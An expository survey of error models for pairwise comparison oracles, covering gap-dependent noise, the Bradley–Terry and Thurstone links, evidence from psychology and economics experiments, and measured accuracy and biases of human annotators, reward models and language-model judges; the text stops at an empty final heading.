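# Gap-dependent noise in pairwise comparisons and its effect on preference-learning guarantees

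## Comparison oracles and the models of their errors

A comparison oracle is a person, trained model or computer program that takes in two items and reports, possibly wrongly, which is better. Chess ratings, consumer surveys and much of the training of language models rely on such reports, because people often find it easier to choose between two things than to put a number on either. Many proofs about learning from comparisons assume that the oracle is more accurate than a coin flip by at least some fixed amount on every pair. This assumption usually fails when a judge compares two nearly equal items, and proofs that rely on it then no longer apply.

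An eye examination is an everyday example of a comparison oracle. The optician swaps one lens for another and asks "better or worse?", then works towards a prescription from the answers alone, without the patient ever rating sharpness in numbers. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) uses this example alongside the fitting of hearing aids. The patient answers easily at first, when the lenses differ a lot, but is partly guessing towards the end, when they differ by the smallest available step.

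Developers of language models collect answers of the same form. For the dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators per sample read two responses to the same prompt and placed the pair on a scale that ran from one response being "much better", through "slightly better", to the other being "much better". From such data a developer can train a reward model, a program that gives any single response a score, so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains the appeal: a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still pick the better of two with confidence. The judge can also be a language model. *Introspective X Training* (2026) had one compare pairs of training documents, since scores given one document at a time bunched together when the documents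 were much alike. (That is also the situation in which a comparison is hardest.)

### Gap, accuracy, link and signal

Suppose that each item x has a true value v(x), and that larger is better. The gap between x and y is Δ = v(x) − v(y). In optimisation, one usually minimises an objective f, so Δ = f(y) − f(x), and a positive gap still means that x is better. The oracle's accuracy on a pair is the probability that it names the better item.

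A link function σ turns the signed gap Δ into the probability that the oracle answers "x". *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) requires σ to be strictly increasing and to satisfy σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ). The second condition implies that σ(0) = 1/2 and rules out a judge that tends to favour whichever item comes first. The oracle's accuracy is then σ(|Δ|).

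The signal ρ is an oracle's average score when a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers and is right with probability σ(|Δ|), then ρ = 2σ(|Δ|) − 1. A coin flip has signal 0, a judge who is right three times in four has signal 1/2, and a perfect judge has signal 1. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) bases its model on ρ as a function of the gap, and the algorithm need not know the function's exact shape. This applies to hard votes, which are answers of +1 or −1 without a reported confidence. An oracle that also reports its confidence needs a separate condition.

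### The error models

In the simplest model, the oracle makes no errors and always names the better item, however small the gap. Its answers still reveal only the order of the items. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) illustrates this with two functions, the distance of a point from the origin and the logarithm of one plus that distance. Their graphs are quite different, but they rank every pair of points identically, so no number of exact comparisons can tell them apart.

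Under uniform-margin noise, the oracle is right with probability at least 1/2 + p on every untied pair, where the margin p is fixed and 0 < p ≤ 1/2. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) call this the bounded-error model in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*. It is convenient because, if repeated answers are independent, an algorithm can simulate the exact model with high probability by querying the same pair many times and taking the majority answer. The number of repetitions depends on p and the desired confidence, but not on the pair.

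Under gap-dependent noise, accuracy is σ(|Δ|) for some link σ, and it falls towards 1/2 as the gap falls to zero. When the link is smooth, accuracy for small gaps is about 1/2 + γ|Δ|, where γ, the slope at the tie, is the link's derivative at zero. Jamieson and colleagues had earlier stated a looser condition that covers both this case and the uniform margin. It requires accuracy to be at least 1/2 + min(a, c|Δ|^β), where a and c are positive constants and the flatness exponent β controls how this bound changes near a tie. At β = 0 the bound doesn't depend on the gap, so the margin is uniform. At β = 1 the bound rises linearly near the tie, as accuracy does for any link with positive slope. At β = 2 the bound starts out flat, and a gap of 0.1 guarantees accuracy only c/100 above chance.

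The threshold model does not use probability. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021), in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, let the oracle err only when the larger of two positive values is at most 1 + μ times the smaller. With μ = 0.1, the oracle always compares 100 and 111 correctly, but it can give any answer on 100 and 109, including the one that hurts the algorithm most. Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, use a fixed difference δ instead of a fixed factor. Taking logarithms of the values converts the factor 1 + μ into the difference δ = ln(1 + μ), so a factor of 1.1 becomes a difference of about 0.095. Compared with a smooth link, the threshold model allows more errors near a tie, where the oracle may be wrong every time, and none beyond the threshold.

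The table sets the models side by side, with the better item named first so that Δ is positive.

| Model | Probability of a right answer | As the gap shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Uniform-margin | at least 1/2 + p | stays at 1/2 + p or above |
| Gap-dependent, smooth link | σ(Δ) | falls to 1/2, roughly as 1/2 + γΔ |
| Gap-dependent, general exponent β > 0 | at least 1/2 + min(a, cΔ^β) | the lower bound falls to 1/2 |
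| Threshold | 1 if the larger value exceeds 1 + μ times the smaller; otherwise anything from 0 to 1 | no promise at all |

Researchers also use several of these error models as simulated judges. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from preferences, includes one judge that is always right, one that follows a smooth link, and one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time whatever the gap, which is uniform-margin noise with p = 0.4. Another judge declares two items equal when their total rewards differ by less than a set threshold.

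### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone links

Two links dominate the literature. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve,

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

If each item has a strength π = e^v, the same formula reads π(x) / (π(x) + π(y)), so an item with twice the strength of its rival wins two times in three. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The curve of win probability against the gap has slope 1/4 at a tie. A noisier judge has a flatter curve, modeled by dividing the gap by a larger temperature τ, which makes the slope 1/(4τ). Language-model work usually uses this link, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences".

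Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 starts from a mechanism, which he meant as an account of human judgement. The oracle perceives each value with its own independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s, and reports whichever perceived value is larger. The difference of the two errors has standard deviation √2·s, so

σ(Δ) = Φ(Δ / (√2·s)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope at the tie is 1/(2√π·s). If s = 1/√2 the link is simply Φ(Δ), with slope 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

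Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits to data. The next table shows why by comparing the accuracy of the standard logistic link at four gaps with the accuracy of a normal link, in the last column, stretched to have the same slope of 1/4.

| Gap Δ | Accuracy, logistic | Excess over 1/2 | Signal ρ | Accuracy, normal link of equal slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
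| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.5025 |
| 0.1 | 0.5250 | 0.0250 | 0.050 | 0.5250 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.2311 | 0.462 | 0.7346 |
| 3 | 0.9526 | 0.4526 | 0.905 | 0.9699 |

A gap of 1 on the logistic curve corresponds to about 174 Elo points in chess. Near a tie, the columns agree to four decimals because only the slope matters there. At a gap of 3, the logistic judge errs about once in 21 comparisons and the normal judge about once in 33. Chayti and colleagues also consider an arctangent link, under which errors on easy pairs are even more common. When scaled to the same slope, it gives a probability of only 0.872 of a correct answer at a gap of 3.

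### Why no fixed margin fits

No uniform margin p > 0 holds for the logistic model at every nonzero gap. The logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, so accuracy at gap Δ is at most 1/2 + Δ/4, which is less than the required 1/2 + p whenever Δ < 4p. With p = 0.2, the bottom two rows of the table meet the margin and the row for 0.1 fails. With p = 0.02, the row for 0.1 passes and the row for 0.01 fails. With p = 0.002, all four rows pass, but accuracy at a gap of 0.005, which is not in the table, exceeds 1/2 by only 0.00125. Reducing p narrows the range of gaps that fail but never eliminates it. The same is true of any continuous link, since σ(0) = 1/2.

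The uniform-margin assumption does hold when the gaps between items have a positive minimum. If no two items on a list lie closer than 0.1, the logistic judge satisfies a uniform margin with p = 0.024, and theorems about uniform margins apply to that list. However, the closest pair sets p for every pair on the list. There is no such minimum gap for an algorithm that chooses its own points and compares them at ever smaller distances.

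The original papers use p for different quantities. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization*, El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues (2026) use it for the margin, so an oracle that is right nine times in ten on every pair has p = 0.4. The same oracle would have p = 0.9 in the notation of Chen and colleagues, where p is the accuracy, and p = 0.1 in that of Addanki and colleagues and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), where p is the probability of an error. Saha and colleagues use p for the exponent called β above. From here on, p always means the margin.

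### Guarantees, gradients and stationary points

A guarantee is a theorem that if the oracle's errors follow a given model, a stated number of comparisons is enough to bring the result within a stated distance of the right one. Ajtai and colleagues prove one for the threshold model with a fixed difference δ. Their method takes at most 2n^(3/2) comparisons to find, among n items, one whose value is within 2δ of the best. For 10,000 items, that is at most two million comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about fifty million.

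They also show that no deterministic method can guarantee better than 2δ. Suppose three items have values 0, δ and 2δ. The model allows the oracle to report that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. These answers form a cycle, so they give no way to tell the items apart, and the method may pick the worst one.

If a real judge violates the error model that a guarantee assumes, the guarantee no longer applies, though the method may still work.

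In optimisation the items are points in a space of d dimensions, for example settings of the d parameters of a model, and the aim is to make a cost f small. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of the d slopes of f at x. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length ‖∇f(x)‖ is the rate of that rise. A function is smooth, in the sense that this literature uses, if its gradient cannot change abruptly: for some constant L,

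‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

An ε-stationary point is one where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε. For f(x) = x²/2, the gradient is x, L is 1, and the ε-stationary points are those within ε of the minimum. A function with many local minima also has zero gradient at non-global minima and saddle points. Guarantees for such functions are commonly stated in terms of stationarity because finding the global minimum can be infeasible.

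El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues give an example under uniform-margin noise. If f is smooth, bounded below and varies along only k directions, their search method brings the average length of the gradient over the run down to ε. It uses k/(p²ε²) comparisons, up to a constant factor that does not depend on k, p or ε. Halving either the margin or ε therefore quadruples the number of comparisons.

Smoothness also makes near-ties hard to avoid here. From an ε-stationary point, a step of length h changes f by at most εh + Lh²/2. If L = 1 and ε = h = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.00015, and the standard logistic judge picks the better point with probability at most about 0.50004. A longer step could widen the gap, but most of that gap may come from the curvature of f, which tells the method little about which direction decreases f. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues conclude that, in their problem,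 comparisons carry the least information where a method must establish that it has reached a stationary point.

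## Why close items are misjudged, and what measurements show

A judge's impressions of two items are imperfect, and a small error in them can reverse a small difference. Psychologists have built two models on this idea, one for a judge who looks at each item once and one for a judge who keeps looking. In both, accuracy is 1/2 at a tie and increases with the gap, with a positive slope at the tie. Experiments with people and with language models mostly find lower accuracy on closer pairs, which is consistent with both models. The experiments provide less evidence about what happens right at the tie, and in several of them the gap is measured from the same judgements being studied.

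### One noisy impression of each item

In Thurstone's method, one person repeatedly compares the same two stimuli, such as two lights of nearly equal brightness. The person does not always pick the same light as brighter. Moscati writes in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that Thurstone attributed this to errors of judgement, distraction and changes in sensitivity. Thurstone counted the light the person picked more than half the time as the brighter one.

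Thurstone's link follows from letting the larger of two noisy impressions win. If x is better than y by a gap Δ > 0, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two impressions, the answer is right when

v(x) + e₁ > v(y) + e₂, which is the same as e₂ − e₁ < Δ.

The variances of independent errors add, so e₂ − e₁ is normal with variance 2s², and it is below Δ with probability Φ(Δ / (√2·s)). With s = 1, the judge is right 53% of the time at a gap of 0.1, 76% at a gap of 1 and 92% at a gap of 2.

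The errors need not be normal for this argument to hold. It is enough that the difference of the errors is symmetric about zero and has a continuous density g. Accuracy is then 1/2 plus the area under g between 0 and Δ, which is about 1/2 + g(0)Δ when the gap is small. The slope at the tie, γ, is therefore the density of the judge's noise at zero, and the flatness exponent β is 1 whenever that density is positive. (Errors with a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, give exactly the logistic link.) An exponent of 2 would require the density to be zero at zero, which would be odd for an error of perception.

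Uniform-margin noise fits this picture only if the judge makes no error at all on a fraction 2p of occasions and guesses on the rest. Accuracy is then 2p + (1 − 2p)/2 = 1/2 + p at every gap, however small. That might describe someone who either reads both answers properly or doesn't read them, but it is hard to see how it could describe someone comparing two lights.

Nobody observes true values directly, so the model is hard to test. With a single pair, one can always choose a gap that reproduces the observed win rate. A test needs either an outside measure of the gap or at least three items. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, the gap in each pair is 1 under Thurstone's curve with s = 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so A should beat C 92% of the time, compared with 76% if the error rate were constant.

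### Evidence that builds up over time

A person who finds a choice hard usually takes longer over it. Evidence-accumulation models include this by letting the judge keep collecting impressions until they favour one side strongly enough. In the simplest version, the drift-diffusion model, a running tally starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at an average rate mΔ, where m measures how well the judge picks up differences. Random noise also moves the tally up and down, adding one unit of variance per unit of time. The judge answers when the tally reaches b, for the right answer, or −b, for the wrong one. This gives

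accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bmΔ)),

average time = bρ / (mΔ).

The first formula is the logistic link again, with slope bm/2 at the tie. The second gives the average time, which is the tally's average finishing point divided by its average speed, mΔ. The tally finishes at b or −b, so its average finishing point is b times the signal ρ. As the gap shrinks, ρ shrinks in proportion, so the average time levels off at b² instead of growing without limit.

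Decisions between close items are therefore slower and less accurate. If 2bm = 1, so that accuracy follows the standard logistic curve, a decision at a gap of 1 takes on average 92% as long as a decision at a tie, and a decision at a gap of 3 takes 60% as long.

The judge can improve accuracy by waiting for more evidence, which means a larger b. Doubling b doubles the slope at the tie but quadruples the time spent on ties. If all the gaps halve, the judge has to double b and spend four times as long per pair to keep the same accuracy. No finite b produces a uniform margin.

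### Gambles for small stakes

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee brought Thurstone's approach into economics with an experiment at Harvard in 1949, which they published in 1951. To measure what sums of money were worth to people, they needed to know when a person is indifferent between two options. In the design Moscati describes, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session, then saw a poker-dice hand and a sum of money M, between 2.5 cents and $5.07. A subject who accepted the gamble rolled five dice, won M if the roll beat the hand, and lost 5 cents otherwise. The subjects knew the odds of winning, which ranged from two in three to about one in a hundred.

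Subjects did not always give the same answer when offered the same gamble again. Mosteller and Nogee treated this inconsistency as normal and defined indifference as accepting half the time. With the utility u of no change set to 0 and that of losing 5 cents set to −1, a subject is indifferent to a gamble that wins a prize M with probability q and otherwise loses 5 cents when q·u(M) − (1 − q) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − q)/q. A subject who accepted half the time at a winning probability of 1/3 valued the prize at 2. For other prizes, the left-hand side of the first equation is the utility gap between accepting and refusing. One undergraduate chose so erratically that no utility curve could describe his choices.

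The ordering of offers doesn't depend on the subject's choices, since at fixed odds a bigger prize is a better offer whatever his tastes. The size of the gap in units of utility is less independent, because it is calculated from the same subject's half-acceptance points. It also assumes that subjects took the stated odds at face value, and Ward Edwards later found that bettors' subjective probabilities differ from the mathematical ones. In one check on new choices, Mosteller and Nogee used each subject's utility curve to predict his decisions on more complicated gambles. The predictions were roughly right in direction but worse than they had hoped.

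### A constant error rate, or errors that depend on the gap?

In 1994 two teams of economists compared theories of choice under risk, and each had to assume how people make mistakes. David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed that a person chooses the less preferred gamble with the same probability on every question, which is uniform-margin noise with p equal to 1/2 minus the error rate. John Hey and Chris Orme assumed that a person perceives the difference in utility between the two gambles plus a normally distributed error, and chooses according to the sign of the sum, which is Thurstone's curve.

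*Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) fitted both assumptions to the same data. Eighty subjects answered 100 questions of the form "which of these two gambles do you prefer?" and answered them again several days later, in a new order and with left and right swapped. One randomly chosen question counted for real money. Carbone and Hey combined each error model with nine theories of preference and fitted every combination to each subject's answers from the first session, the second session, and both together, for a total of 4,320 models.

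The constant error rate generally did better, but subjects differed sharply. Carbone and Hey ranked the eighteen combinations separately for each subject, and often either the nine with a constant error rate or the nine with gap-dependent errors took nearly all the top places. They concluded that looking for one error model for all subjects would be seriously misleading.

This is the best evidence in the section for something like a uniform margin. The main difficulty, as Carbone and Hey point out, is that one can be sure of the error model only if one already knows the subject's true preferences, and they had to estimate both from the same answers. The simplest of the nine theories partly avoids this problem because it ranks gambles by expected money, so the gap is a known sum. With that theory, gap-dependent errors fitted better for 28 of the 80 subjects on the first occasion and 40 on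 the second. But expected money is a poor measure of the gap for anyone who dislikes risk.

The constant rate may also fit better for a statistical reason. Under Hey and Orme's model, a choice against a large difference in utility is extremely improbable, so a few lapses of attention, or a slightly wrong theory of preference, can make the fit much worse. Under a constant rate, all mistakes are equally probable. A few careless answers on easy questions could therefore make a subject look like a constant-error subject even if their accuracy does fall to 1/2 near a tie.

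Later experiments suggest that both kinds of error occur. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had participants face decision problems twice and found that the constant-error model generally performed poorly. Hey and Orme's model, however, implied too many violations of dominance, meaning choices of a gamble that is worse than its rival in some respect and better in none. People seldom make that mistake, even when the difference in utility is small, presumably because they can see which gamble is better without weighing trade-offs.

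The third candidate in that experiment was the random-preference model, in which a person's tastes vary a little from one choice to the next. When two gambles are close in value, the person's answers vary because some of these tastes favour one gamble and some the other. But no taste favours a dominated gamble, so the model implies no violations of dominance, and Loomes and Sugden observed a few. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared the approaches on two samples of 46 subjects, each of whom made 90 choices. The best fit came from random preferences combined with a "tremble", a small fixed chance of answering at random.

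A tremble is easy to add to any link. If the judge answers at random with probability t and otherwise follows σ, then

accuracy = (1 − t)σ(|Δ|) + t/2.

With t = 0.1, accuracy never exceeds 95%, even on the easiest pairs, and its slope at the tie is 10% lower. Accuracy at the tie is still 1/2, so a constant component in people's errors, which these experiments support, does not restore the uniform margin.

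### Annotators and reward models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on training language models with human comparisons, reports the same pattern. Hired labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers labeled some of the comparisons themselves to check quality. Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and one written by a person, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from a single model trained with reinforcement learning. Classifying difficulty by the source of the summaries is crude, but it does not depend on anyone's verdict about the particular pair.

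Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so their agreement rate differs from their accuracy. If their errors are independent and their signals are ρ₁ and ρ₂, they agree with probability (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/2. For two equally good judges, 80% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and 65% agreement to about 77%. These are upper limits on the average accuracy, because the pairs within each group vary in difficulty. Even on the hard comparisons, then, the judges did noticeably better than chance on average. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed with each other. Some of the original disagreement may have come from details that one of them had missed, though people also persuade one another in discussion.

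Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) breaks down reward model accuracy by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. Annotators picked the better of two responses and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and measured how often each scored the chosen response higher.

| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
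|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

The decline is regular, and all three rows approach 50%. The last row, from a judge working outside its own subject, falls much less steeply. The "gap" in this table is rated by the same annotator whose choice counts as the right answer. An annotator who is unsure which response is better has probably chosen almost at random, and no reward model could agree with such choices much more than half the time. By the formula above, 55.3% agreement could mean that annotator and model were each right about 66% of the time, or that the model was always right and the annotator was right 55.3% of the time. The training also steepened the decline somewhat, because Meta required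 a larger difference in score for pairs with a stronger stated preference. The table is therefore good evidence that labels carry little information near a tie, but weaker evidence about the reward models' own errors.

### Language models as judges

When a language model is the judge, researchers can measure the gap using separate reference scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, where each response had a reference score between 0 and 1. GPT-5's accuracy rose steadily with the difference in reference score, from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones.

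Landesberg also had GPT-5 score each response separately. It used only about twenty different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When tied pairs had different reference scores, a direct comparison nearly always produced a preference, and it was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores were too coarse to show.

Landesberg uses the reference scores supplied with the dataset and does not rebuild them from human votes. Errors in these scores would matter most for small gaps, where a slight error can change which response counts as better. Part of the fall to 66.3% may therefore come from errors in the reference scores rather than from GPT-5. The figure is also an average over a range of small gaps, and by itself it is compatible with a uniform margin of p = 0.16. Testing whether accuracy approaches 1/2 as the gap shrinks would require much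 finer gap groups and reference scores reliable enough to order nearly equal pairs.

Another way to test a judge, which doesn't require knowing the right answer for each pair, is to ask it twice, with the two texts in opposite orders, and check whether it picks the same text. Brocai and Becker (2026) did this in *Pair Difficulty Matters* with six judges on two sets of 200 texts. The first set contained reading passages that teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding, and the gap is the difference in the Bradley–Terry values fitted to the teachers' answers. The second contained school essays that human raters had graded from 1 to 6. In both sets the gap comes from human judgments and doesn't depend on the language models, which avoids the kind of circularity found in *Llama 2*.

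| How often the judge picked the same text in both orders | Passages, closest quarter of pairs | Passages, widest quarter | Essays, same grade | Essays, one grade apart | Essays, two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 73% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 80% | 94% |
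| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 32% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 81% | 95% |

In both sets, every judge was more consistent on pairs with wider gaps. The essay grades are whole numbers, so two essays with the same grade may still differ a little in quality, and Brocai and Becker expect this coarseness to make the contrast less clear. They chose small models because larger ones perform near the ceiling on these texts, so the percentages should not be assumed to apply to the strongest current judges.

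The four open-weight judges ran without randomness, so repeating a question in the same order gives the same answer. Their mistakes are not the moment-to-moment fluctuations Thurstone described. A smooth error curve can still describe such a judge as an average over many pairs, each with its own fixed error. Addanki and colleagues call such errors persistent, and a majority vote over repeated identical questions does not remove them.

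Brocai and Becker also looked at groups of three texts. They counted a verdict that changed with the order of the texts as a tie, and found no cycles for any judge. In 3.6% to 29.3% of the groups, the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but did separate A from C. This pattern is expected if judges are undecided on close pairs, because two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough.

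A judge's consistency on wide gaps predicted how well its overall ranking matched the human one much better than its consistency on close pairs did. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text set, the correlation was 0.90 for wide gaps and 0.25 for close pairs. With only twelve points, the second is not distinguishable from zero. Despite its inconsistent verdicts, Gemma 3 4B ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4 nano.

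When judges are allowed to answer "tie", difficulty with close pairs can show up as ties instead of errors. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) measured this on search results, using relevance labels as the standard. With ties excluded, even the weakest judge was right on more than 85% of the pairs. Judges typically failed by calling a good and a bad passage equal. Accuracy that excludes ties can therefore look excellent even when a judge misses many real differences.

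Near-tie noise cannot account for all of these numbers. A judge with independent errors and two possible answers would repeat its choice at least half the time after a swap, even if it were only guessing, because agreement is (1 + ρ²)/2. Gemma 3 4B repeated its choice on only 9% of the closest passages, and when its verdict changed, it almost always favoured the first text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping the answers made Llama 3 8B inconsistent on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, against 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Independent guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would produce an inconsistency rate of at most two thirds. Averaging over both orders does not always help. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found that, on pairs whose worse answer looks better on the surface, 50 judges agreed with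 human labels only 45.6% of the time after such averaging, and no gap-dependent link allows accuracy below one half.

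## Errors that the gap does not explain

A link function has only one input, the gap, so it predicts the same accuracy on any two pairs with equal gaps. Real judges don't always fit this prediction. They find some pairs easier to compare than others with the same gap, they can favour an irrelevant feature such as length, and they may repeat the same mistake however often they are asked. Their preferences sometimes form a cycle, which leaves no values from which to calculate a gap. These problems affect different steps of a guarantee, and researchers have proposed different repairs.

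### Similar items are easier to compare

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Edward Russo published in 1969, prison inmates in Michigan looked at pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, and the gap in area was the same for both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. On the standard logistic curve, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of 1.73 and 0.71.

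He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, use this result to motivate a model that Henry Halff proposed in 1976. The model divides the gap by a distance between the items:

accuracy = σ(|Δ| / dist(x, y)).

The distance measures how different the items are, and a larger distance moves accuracy closer to 1/2. It must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. If all distances equal 1, the model reduces to an ordinary link.

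Thurstone's mechanism may explain why similarity matters. If the errors in the two impressions have correlation r, their difference has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)), which plays the role of the distance. People probably misjudge two rectangles of similar shape in much the same way, so most of the error cancels. With s = 1 and a gap of 0.5, accuracy is 64% when the errors are independent and 87% when r = 0.9.

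The model also helps explain choices involving dominated gambles, which were a problem for Hey and Orme's theory. In a later experiment, which He and Natenzon describe, researchers adjusted a risky and a safe lottery for each of 21 Caltech undergraduates until the student chose each about half the time. Students chose a third lottery, which dominated the safe one, 95% of the time over the safe lottery but only 78% of the time over the risky one. The model divides the gap by the distance between the gambles, so it predicts few mistakes when a gamble is close to the one that dominates it, even if the gap is small.

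A guarantee uses the gap to set a minimum accuracy, and this minimum does not hold if the constants come from pairs that are unusually easy to compare. But if no distance exceeds some maximum M, accuracy is at least σ(|Δ|/M), so the guarantee still holds with γ/M in place of the slope γ.

Errors in inferring the gap from a win rate are harder to fix. A 75% win rate could come from a small gap between similar items or a larger gap between dissimilar ones, and choices among a finite list of items do not uniquely determine values and distances. In later work, He and Natenzon (2024) give conditions under which choices among items with measurable attributes determine both.

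Similarity could even help a search method that compares nearby points. If distance is proportional to step length, halving a short step roughly halves both the gap and the distance, so accuracy hardly changes. Comparisons would still become harder near a stationary point, where the function is flat. The rectangle and lottery comparisons do not test whether judges behave this way at very short steps.

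### Biased judges

Suppose that the better of two answers is also the shorter, and that a judge's preference for longer answers reduces the gap it perceives by b. Its accuracy is then σ(Δ − b). On the logistic curve with Δ = 0.2 and b = 0.5, one vote is right 43% of the time, while the majority of 101 independent votes is right only about 7% of the time. The guarantee fails because adding votes makes the majority less accurate when each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens only when Δ < b, so the closest pairs are the most vulnerable.

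Position bias is easy to measure by swapping the items. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges this way. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from that by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Large models can also be inconsistent on difficult material. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

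Position bias violates the condition σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ). Choosing the order at random for each query restores it, as *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) proves in a few lines. However, this makes near-tie noise worse. If the first position adds b to an item's apparent value, the judge's accuracy with random ordering is

[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)] / 2.

This probability is above 1/2 for every positive gap, but for the logistic link its slope at a gap of zero is only σ(b)(1 − σ(b)). With b = 2, the judge picks the first item in 88% of exact ties, and the slope under random ordering is 0.105, compared with 0.25 when b = 0.

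Changing the order cannot remove a bias that depends on the item, such as a preference for length. On Mukherjee and Sitaram's pairs, where the worse answer looks better, averaging over both orders lowered the judges' accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, because position bias had been hiding part of the length bias. After averaging, 72% of the judges scored below chance, although their median accuracy on an easier set was 89%. These pairs are adversarial by design, so the figures do not measure how often bias decides an ordinary comparison.

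Comparisons alone may not reveal a judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose that every extra hundred words adds 0.3 to an answer's apparent value. The judge then behaves like an unbiased judge whose values are v(x) plus 0.3 for every hundred words. Measured against those values, its accuracy follows a smooth link and falls to 1/2 at a tie, so it passes every test of the error model. The guarantee still holds, but it applies to the length-inflated values instead of v(x).

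One therefore needs outside information, either an assumption about which features are irrelevant or some trusted human votes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) takes the first approach. On average across biased judges, adding a bias term to the ranking model raised the share of the true top five items it identified from 61% to 85%. The correction would be wrong if people really preferred longer answers for their length.

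Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combine LLM judges' votes with human ones. They model the judge's reward difference as the human's plus a deviation, and estimate both together. They warn that calibrating the judge beforehand on a reference sample may not be enough if an algorithm then chooses which pairs to compare, because errors that cancel over the sample need not cancel over the chosen pairs. Their method therefore looks for pairs that help separate the human reward from the judge's deviation. In tests on human votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, it reduced the average estimated loss from using the learned reward by 29.1%, compared with a design that chose pairs without regard to this distinction.

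*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge's predictions on many prompts and corrects them with the differences between judge and human on the prompts that people have rated. The method gives less weight to a poor judge, so in large samples its estimates are at least as precise as those from the human votes alone.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) recounts a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

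Another repair is to train a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, using human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's classifier reached 84.6% on the same adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The activations evidently contained some information about quality that the judges' verdicts did not reflect.

### Errors that repeat

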